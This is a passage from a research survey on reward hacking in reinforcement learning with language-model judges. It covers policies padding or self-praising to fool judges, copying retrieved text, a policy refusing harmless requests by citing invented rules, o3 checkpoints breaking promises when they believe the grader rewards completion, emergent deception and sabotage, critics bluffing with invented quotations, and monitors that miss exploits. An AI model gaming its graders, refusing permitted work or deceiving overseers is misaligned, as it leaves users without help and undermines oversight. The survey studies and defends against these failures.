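| Format bias | 27.3 | – |
| Tone bias | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On IFBench, all three policies that exploited a bias ended up worse than the untrained model. On HealthBench, exploiting the lexical and tone biases erased part or most of the gain from training, while self-praise left the model 6.7 points below its starting score. Self-praise took the longest to surface and was the most harmful bias on both benchmarks.

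A general benchmark could have hidden the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, while the one trained with the clean judge scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same features as the biased judge.

### Dating the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the logs that any team would have: the step, the prompt, the answer, the combined reward and the rubric. It cannot see the clean score or the bonus. It works roughly as a person would:

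1. Compare answers from early and late in training.
2. Guess which feature the policy might be exploiting.
3. Write code to count that feature at different steps.
4. Narrow down the steps where it took off.
5. Read high-scoring answers from around that point, and raise an alert only if the guess holds up.

The table adds up each detector's distance from the reference onsets over the six runs.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed |
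|---|---|---|
| The agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| The agent, with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 |
| Monitor that checks sampled steps one at a time | 217, over three runs | 3 |

The best version's dates were off by an average of 20 steps across six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of the 120 steps of total error, though its date was still within the reference range. The average error on the other five runs was 7.6 steps. The monitor read the policy's reasoning as well as its answers but never compared one step with another, and it missed all three HealthBench runs. Showing it the rewards did not help. A polite closing looks harmless in a single answer and can be recognised as an exploit only from its spread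 across hundreds of answers.

These results probably overstate the agent's ability. The agent examined finished runs, so it could work backwards from answers in which the exploit was obvious. A team watching a live run cannot do this. Each run also contained a single planted bias with a large bonus. The comparison used only the six runs in which hacking occurred, so it does not measure the false-alarm rate. The clean score is also limited because it comes from a language model with its own biases.

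### Copied text that looks faithful

Another study, from November 2026, checked policies against correct answers instead of a clean judge. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant documents and a model uses them to answer. Researchers often grade such answers with a reference-free judge, which checks whether the documents support the answer's claims.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies with GRPO and the related algorithm GDPO. The rewards were word-overlap measures that take little compute and are meant to approximate judges' criteria, rather than scores from a judge. The policies learned to copy the retrieved text. A reference-free judge would rate the copied answers as highly faithful, because a document always supports its own sentences.

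The trained policies scored 0.21 accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions to be answered yes, no or maybe, compared with 0.51 for the base model. Only answers that a policy states itself count, so a response that copies a passage without committing to an answer gets no credit, which probably explains why accuracy fell below chance. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). When a policy stated its answer before copying, the copied text did not affect the answer.

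Nagori also tested common countermeasures in a factorial experiment with six matched random seeds. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone but reached 0.99 with a penalty for bad formatting. A team that added the penalty and checked only the formatting would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Missing scores hid some of the damage. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used automatic measure, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. If 35 of 100 answers have no score and the other 65 average 0.95, the reported average is 0.95, but it would be 0.62 if the missing scores were counted as zero.

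The copying recurred in three model families and on a general-knowledge benchmark. The study shows that a judge can approve an exploit that the policy learned elsewhere, which matters whenever researchers use a judge to check a run trained on another reward. It does not show a policy learning a judge's weaknesses by trial and error, because the judge never supplied the reward.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found a similar problem with a reward for faithfulness, which rose with every sentence the policy copied instead of writing its own. A penalty on KL divergence kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. A penalty on copying led the policy to decline most questions. Judged by the copy rate alone, both penalties would have seemed to work.

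### What to watch without gold labels

Most runs have neither a clean score nor correct answers, but researchers can still track several indirect signs.

| What to track | Warning sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Grows along with the score | The task needs more detail |
| Repeated phrases | The same wording spreads across unrelated prompts | Standard advice, such as when to call a doctor |
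| Self-praise | More answers vouch for their own quality | Prompts that ask the policy to check its work |
| Refusals and missing scores | Either becomes more common | Harder prompts, or a software fault |
| A second judge | Its scores stop rising before the training judge's do | It overlooks a real improvement |
| Blind human comparisons | People see no gain where the judge sees one | Too few comparisons |

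To find repeated phrases, a program can count short runs of words in the answers from each checkpoint and list those whose frequency has grown most. This works without guessing in advance what the exploit will be. The list will include harmless phrases, so someone still has to read the answers that contain them and check whether those answers deserved their scores.

When a second judge also scores the policy's answers, the change in the gap between the two judges' scores is more informative than the gap's size. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study of questions that the supplied documents only partly answer, shows how much scores can depend on the judge. One judge, a Claude Haiku model, found unsupported additions in about a quarter of the answers from each of two models. A stronger judge from the same family found them in 56% of one model's answers and 41% of the other's,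 though the researchers call this difference between the models fragile. A gap between the judges is therefore cause for alarm only if it widens during training.

This kind of check worked in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. All the standard training methods raised the faithfulness reward, but two judges that compared whole answers preferred none of the resulting policies to the base model. The check fails if the other judges share the bias that the policy exploits, as the Arena-Hard scores in CHERRL suggest can happen. Some policies also learn outputs that earn undeservedly high scores even from judges that reason before scoring.

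People can check whether the policy is exploiting the judge with fairly few comparisons. Suppose they compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which. If the two policies are equally good, the current one should win about 40 to 60 of the pairs. If people choose it 52 times and the judge chose it 75 times, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A hundred pairs are too few to detect a small loss of quality, so the sample should include many of the answers that the judge scored highest, where an exploit would be most common.

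The policy's written reasoning is a less reliable sign of exploitation. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in three environments with exploitable rewards. In one, the policy had to link two words through common phrases and then list possible objections to its own links. A judge read the whole response to decide whether the links were valid, so the policy could score higher by leaving out the objections. In another, the policy earned more reward for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. The policy learned to do this, and its reasoning rarely mentioned why it treated users differently.

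The researchers compared this with prompt optimization, which, as in Wahi's system, rewrites a model's instructions and leaves its weights alone. The resulting instructions often described the exploit plainly, so prompt optimization against a judge could reveal some of the judge's weaknesses to anyone who reads them. The comparison somewhat favoured prompt optimization, because the exploits were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning and most of the optimization runs explicitly asked for exploits. To validate the judges that detected hacking and mentions of it, two people each labelled 120 examples. The judges agreed with the human labels 88% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 93% of the time.

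*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a sign of exploitation called the "self-internalization gap", which needs no judge because it is calculated from the probabilities that the policy assigns to text. In the paper's experiments, the measure followed the scores of stronger judges and detected when a policy trained with a weak judge had stopped improving.

Sometimes the first sign of exploitation is an odd result. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a project to teach a model to decline unanswerable questions, in which GPT-4o judged some of the answers against known ones. One run in a larger set of experiments looked anomalous, and the cause turned out to be that the policy was exploiting the judge. The researchers never saw the behaviour again after they switched to a simpler judge, though this was not a controlled comparison.

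### What exploitation may teach beyond the task

A policy that has learned to please one judge might also have learned a more general strategy of working out what is scoring it and doing whatever that scorer rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in models from OpenAI. Such a model is hard to tell from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

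To separate the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leaders, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of an o3 checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who valued honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who valued finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

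| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint was breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty. The comparison with the early checkpoint is harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered its rate, possibly by mentioning honesty so often.

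A second test used trivial choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Over 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed little during training. Højmark and colleagues also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

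The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so they differ from the released model, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that such training does not always have this effect.

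In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models knowledge of specific ways to cheat on programming tasks. Reinforcement learning then strengthened those methods because they earned rewards. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* summarises the result by saying that the models went on to show wider misalignment, including deception and sabotage, which the training had not rewarded. Højmark and colleagues interpret findings of this kind as a sign that models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

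Supplying the cheating methods in advance made exploitation far more likely than in an ordinary run, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often the problem would arise unprompted. Cheating on a test is also more blatant than padding an answer or ending it with self-praise. It is still unknown whether a policy that learns those milder habits from a judge becomes less trustworthy elsewhere.

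## Deciding how strong the judge must be

Stronger judges cost more to run, so researchers want to know how weak a judge can be before the policy learns to exploit it. One view is that this depends on the judge's ability relative to the policy's. A judge that works for a small policy may then fail for a larger one, and every new generation of policies would need a stronger judge. Another view is that it depends on the judge's own tendency to err, whatever policy it is scoring. In that case, a team could keep the same judge for as long as it makes few mistakes on the new policies' answers.

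Much of the evidence that exploitation depends on the gap in strength between the policy and the judge also fits the view that it depends on the judge's own errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trains a policy through debates before a weaker judge, reports that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, and comes faster when the judge is weaker still. But replacing a judge with a weaker one both widens the gap and adds errors. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing policy-judge pairs in which the judges differ in strength but the gaps are similar.

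### Two policies and eight judges

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies on grade-school mathematics in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After initial training to imitate 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and stayed frozen. Each judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward increased with the probability the judge assigned to "yes" relative to "no". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with two to four runs per combination.

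Wang measured each judge's quality before training by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. He measured the depth of exploitation by how far the false-positive rate had risen, as a share of how far it could rise:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the rate before training, and FPR is the rate in steps 101 to 150. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the rate rose from 26.5% to 86%, so h is 0.595/0.735, or about 0.8.

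| Policy | Judge | AUC | Depth | Step when depth passed 0.3 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (starts at 33%) | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 49 | 33% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 17 | 25% |
| | Llama 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 23 | 30% |
| | OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 17 | 21% |
| | Llama 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 19 | 11% |
| | OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 13 | 2% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 14 | 9% |
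| 1.5B (starts at 61%) | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 0.41 | 45 | 61% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 0.65 | 23 | 59% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | 0.98 | 18 | 47% |
| | Llama 3B | 0.697 | 0.80 | 34 | 44% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.97 | 17 | 43% |

The judges accepted a growing share of the held-out answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the share rose from 57% to 91%. Accuracy did not detectably improve. Averaged over runs, no combination gained as much as 4 percentage points at any checkpoint, and gains that small could be due to chance. With the weakest judges, accuracy collapsed.

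Most of the accepted answers were ordinary wrong solutions. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best of the eight, scored this solution 0.82 out of 1. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected. A monitor checking for growing length or odd repeated phrases would not have detected the problem.

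The training logs also looked encouraging, with the accuracy of sampled answers rising in 11 combinations, in one case from 23% to 47%. The held-out test instead used the answer a policy gives when it always picks the most probable next word. In the four combinations that Wang checked, training had mostly made the policy give that same answer more often when sampling, much as majority votes did for Wilson and colleagues.

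Flat accuracy might only mean that the training recipe was too weak to teach anything. To check, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward and tested the policies on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its flat accuracy was due to the judges. The smaller one gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance, so we can't conclude much about the judges from its failure to improve. But its collapse to 2% or 9% can be attributed to the judges, since with true answers it ended at about its starting level.

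### What 12 combinations cannot settle

Judges with a higher AUC were exploited less deeply. The rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family of models, the larger judge was also exploited less deeply. Size predicted depth poorly across families, since the depths for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

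To test the gap account, Wang put both abilities on the same scale:

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this gives 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it gives 1.49. On the gap account, the judge with the bigger lead should hold out at least as long. It passed a depth of 0.3 at step 17, against step 45 for the other, and ended up twice as deeply exploited. A second comparison, which Wang had also chosen in advance, came out the same way.

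These comparisons count against the gap account, but they don't establish the judge account. The gap's correlation with depth was −0.30, and the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The two measures are hard to distinguish with only two policies, because the gap is the judge's rescaled AUC minus one of two constants. Neither measure's correlation with the speed of exploitation was distinguishable from zero. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat combinations that share a judge or a policy as independent.

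The main thing missing from the evidence is a judge clearly weaker than the policy, the case that matters most to the gap account. Only one judge, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, was smaller than its policy, and it was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems to the policy's 61%. This judge did about as badly as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, whose depth of 0.97 left almost no room to do worse. All the judges also gave one-word answers without reasoning, and they were tested on only one kind of problem.

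Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation, which seems to conflict with the correlation of −0.69. The results probably differ because Lyu's policies exploited rare, empty answers, and a test on ordinary answers includes few of these. Wang's policies exploited ordinary mistakes, and AUC measures how well a judge catches those.

### Judges that reason before they score

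Letting a judge write out its reasoning before scoring is an obvious way to strengthen it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this on general requests with no fixed right answer. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate it. The non-reasoning judges learned to produce only the score. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well, then trained with GRPO to match its scores. Policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

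The table shows agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 41.7.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
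| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's | 89.3 | Kept rising |

All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking. The training judge gave most of them scores close to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but none prevented it.

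With the last two judges in the table, the gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It was refusing harmless requests by citing invented rules and claiming that its refusals were right. The gold judge kept rewarding this behavior even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred them to the baseline model's outputs about 90% of the time, which put the policy above Gemini 2.5. Two other policies did less well there, so the strategy does not always transfer.

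The reasoning judges were therefore not safer. A judge trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning has probably copied its weaknesses too, so the same outputs mislead both. The reasoning judges that were not trained on that reasoning fit this explanation, because the policies that exploited them did not score highly with the gold judge. But at least some of the weakness is common to several models, since GPT-4.1 shares it and had no part in training any of these judges. Once the policy could mislead the gold judge, that judge's score was no longer a reliable measure of quality.

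More reasoning did help, as measured by the gold judge. Judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens had agreement scores of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively, and those that wrote more tended to produce policies with higher gold scores. Some of the increase in gold scores may again come from better deception. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, slowed the decline but did not stop it.

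Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute to run. The researchers used 32 A100 GPUs to train a policy and another 32 to host the judge. Each run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,800 GPU-hours per run.

### Why agreement on a fixed test did not predict the result

The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the policies trained against them scored at opposite ends of the gold judge's scale. The test measured agreement on a fixed set of answers from other models, so it averaged each judge's mistakes over the whole set. Training instead pushes the policy towards whichever answers the judge overrates most.

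Suppose a judge gives top marks to one kind of worthless answer, which appears once in every 1,000 test answers. This mistake lowers the judge's test accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But a policy trained against the judge may learn to give that kind of answer to every prompt, and the judge will then be wrong every time, even though its test accuracy hasn't changed.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, from Meta, contains two more cases where a fixed test was a poor guide to how well a judge works as a source of reward. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, was the best public model on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2 raised the policy's average on five mathematics competitions from 35.2% to 36.0%. Using an untrained copy of the policy, prompted to act as the judge,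 raised the average to 38.8%.

The second case concerns checkers that compare an answer, such as an equation or a matrix, with a reference answer. The researchers tested them on 168 disputed cases that people had labelled, then used three of the checkers to train a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.3 |
| Rule-based program | 6.0% | 16.3 |
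| Specialised model, 1.5B | 82.7% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 31.8 |

The specialised model did fairly well on the test, but training with it made the policy worse. Training with the rule helped somewhat, although the rule got nearly every test case wrong. The test is unfair to the rule because the researchers had picked cases where it disagreed with OpenAI's o3. On a second set of training problems, most of them with simple numerical answers, all three checkers gave similar results, between 28.7 and 30.5, so a weak checker is less of a risk when answers are easy to check.

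### When a small judge is enough

A small model may be able to recognise a good answer even when its written verdicts are poor. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to take advantage of this. The judge reads a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric. A simple linear formula then turns the list of numbers that the network computes at the last token into the probability that the answer meets the criterion, so the judge doesn't have to write "yes" or "no". The formula is trained on labels from GPT-4o, while the language model stays frozen.

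On a fixed set of science answers, the written verdicts of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an F1 score of 0.44, compared with 0.84 for the probe (averaged over met and unmet criteria, where 1 is perfect). Most of the errors in the written verdicts were false positives, which made up 34% of all written verdicts and 7% of the probe's.

Xie and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, changing only the judge between runs, and had GPT-4o grade the policy on 100 new questions. They fitted separate probes for this training, using fewer labels than they had used for the probes scored on the fixed test.

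| Judge | Fixed-test score | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The fixed test again ranked the judges in the wrong order, with the 8-billion-parameter probe best on the test but worst in training. Late in training, this probe gave a reward above 0.95 to every answer in the eight groups the researchers examined, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005. GRPO would have magnified these differences, which were too small to mean anything. The probe's average reward was about 1.0, but GPT-4o gave the finished policy only 0.506. Rewards from the 1.7-billion-parameter probe varied more between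 answers, but their average of 0.91 was also well above the 0.643 that GPT-4o gave the policy trained with that probe.

The small probe took 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 for the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. The probe's labels cost about $2.43. Using the probe shortened the whole run only from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because several judge calls could run at once and the rest of the training still took time.

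A reader who did not know which policy wrote each answer preferred the trained policy's on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained policy's on 6, so training did improve the answers. It is less certain that the small probe trains a better policy than the 8-billion-parameter judge, because the intervals overlap, each judge had a single run, and GPT-4o supplied both the probe's labels and the final grades. Xie and colleagues do not claim that the probe would withstand a policy that exploits it over a longer run.

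A reference answer also lets a smaller judge work nearly as well as a larger one. In the Meta experiments with the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, a prompted judge of the same size brought the competition average to 38.8% without reference answers, and a 32-billion-parameter judge brought it to 41.9%. With reference answers, the figures were 40.7% and 41.2%, which reduced the larger judge's advantage from about three points to half a point.

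### Training the judge on the policy's own answers

A team can also strengthen a judge by training it on the kind of answers it will have to score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes how the Meta researchers did this for the same policy:

1. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of a set of hard problems.
2. GPT-OSS-120B labelled each answer correct or incorrect.
3. The researchers balanced the two labels, which left 18,774 examples.
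4. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters trained with GRPO to reason about each answer and predict its label.
5. The policy trained on 3,000 problems, with this judge supplying the reward and no reference answers.

For comparison, they trained other copies of the judge on answers from different models.

| Judge | Policy's competition average |
|---|---|
| No training | 35.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% |
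| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on a Llama model's answers | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4% |

Each of the three trained judges got better at assessing the kind of answers it was trained on. Only the one trained on the policy's answers produced a better policy than the prompted judge, and it also beat the much larger model that had supplied its labels. The gain over the prompted judge was 1.5 points, but the prompted judge did better on one of the five competitions.

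The same training on the policy's answers did not help a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters. The average was 37.8%, compared with 38.8% when the same model was only prompted. The researchers take this as evidence that the judge must be well ahead of the policy. But they kept the policy fixed and changed only the judge, so the result could equally be explained by the judge's accuracy alone. Training hardly made the small model more accurate, and a judge that has not improved should not be expected to train a better policy.

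The answers in step 1 came from the policy before reinforcement learning. The researchers did not refresh them, so the judge never trained on what the policy wrote later, when exploitation is most likely. Training the judge took 128 H200 GPUs, twice as many as training the policy. The policy gained 8.2 points with the trained judge, compared with 6.7 when the same model was only prompted to judge.

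## Limiting exploitation during training

Even a strong judge makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, so researchers also try to make exploitation harder during training. Some methods help the judge or correct its errors, and others limit how the policy can change. Mixing rule-based checks into the judge's score, as the Qwen team did, also helps, but only for qualities a program can check.

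### A critic that argues against each solution

A judge that misses an error when reading alone may recognise it once someone points it out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on competition mathematics. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy played two roles, solver and critic:

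1. The solver writes a solution to the problem.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short argument against it.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. With six votes for the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
5. The algorithm updates the policy's weights on both roles.

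The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the experiment tested a judge weaker than its policy, a case Haosen Wang's experiments did not cover.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
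| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points) between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that the critic really raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is too confident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent. They pooled three runs without the critic and four with it, and had only one run with known answers.

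The critic's effect after the peak matters more than the extra two points. Without it, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. A team with no known answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so it could stop at 72.6% only by luck. Training with the critic would let that team stop late and lose little accuracy.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write fake commentary from the judge or the critic, to sound authoritative, and to declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained the fake commentary. The judge's written assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not show these habits in its late answers, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

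### Why the critic needs a word limit

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the researchers' blog post of the same title. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracting reward for any excess. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

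A limit that stops padding can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. The limit also did not make the critic honest. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another told it to attack, but after training the two versions behaved alike. Both pointed out real gaps and quibbled over the wording of problems. The team accepts this because it keeps only the solver after training.

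To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then won mainly by bluffing, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought the accuracy of the policy trained with the weakened judge close to that of the policy trained with the normal judge and no reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

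Several simpler changes failed to limit exploitation. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation than scoring one at a time, contrary to what Motwani and colleagues expected. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the fall steeper. A frozen critic worked no better than no critic.

The experiments also suggest that exploitation spreads easily because a trick that fools the judge on one problem usually works on the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Policies trained on known answers did much better on the training problems than on new ones, but policies trained with a judge earned similar rewards on both. A team that checks its reward on held-out prompts may therefore find almost no gap and wrongly conclude that training is going well. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size made exploitation start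 sooner, so a varied set of prompts offers some protection.

Debate makes training slower and more complicated. Only half of each batch trains the solver, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable. All the evidence comes from mathematics, where what counts as an error doesn't depend on who describes it. In a dispute about whether an essay is moving, the judge would have little to go on except how persuasive each side is.

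### A conflicting result

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with unfounded criticism, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. The solver could still improve because criticism that lowers every solution's score equally leaves the advantages unchanged.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two teams' results to the difficulty of the task. The policy of Wells and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems, and performance at judging the solutions was also near its maximum. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. On this account, neither role had much left to learn about mathematics, so the critic improved mainly at persuasion. This explanation is plausible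 but untested, since the experiments also differed in models and training methods. Both teams agree that a critic will exploit the judge if nothing restrains it.

The judge also has to be good enough to follow the argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with letting one model argue unopposed, and found that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The study did not train the debaters, so the threshold could differ in training. Kenton and colleagues found a related limit when they trained a critic on known answers and rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task.

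### Checking what the critic says

Bluffing no longer earns the critic reward if something outside the debate checks its claims. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to name one thing in an answer that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography. A validator then checks only that point. If the point is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

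The reasoning behind this is that an answer is fully correct only if its weakest point is correct:

all criteria met ⇔ min R(c) = 1 over all criteria c

Here R(c) is 1 if the answer meets criterion c and 0 if not. A perfect critic would always find a criterion with the minimum R(c), so checking that one criterion would replace checking many.

Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies, using a program called FactScore to check claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the results when Qwen3-8B wrote eight sentences about each person.

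| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| A fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic and validator | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic matched or slightly beat exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the checks. FactScore supplied both the reward and the final grade, so some of the gain may reflect FactScore's own errors. The improvement over no training is too large for those errors to explain all of it.

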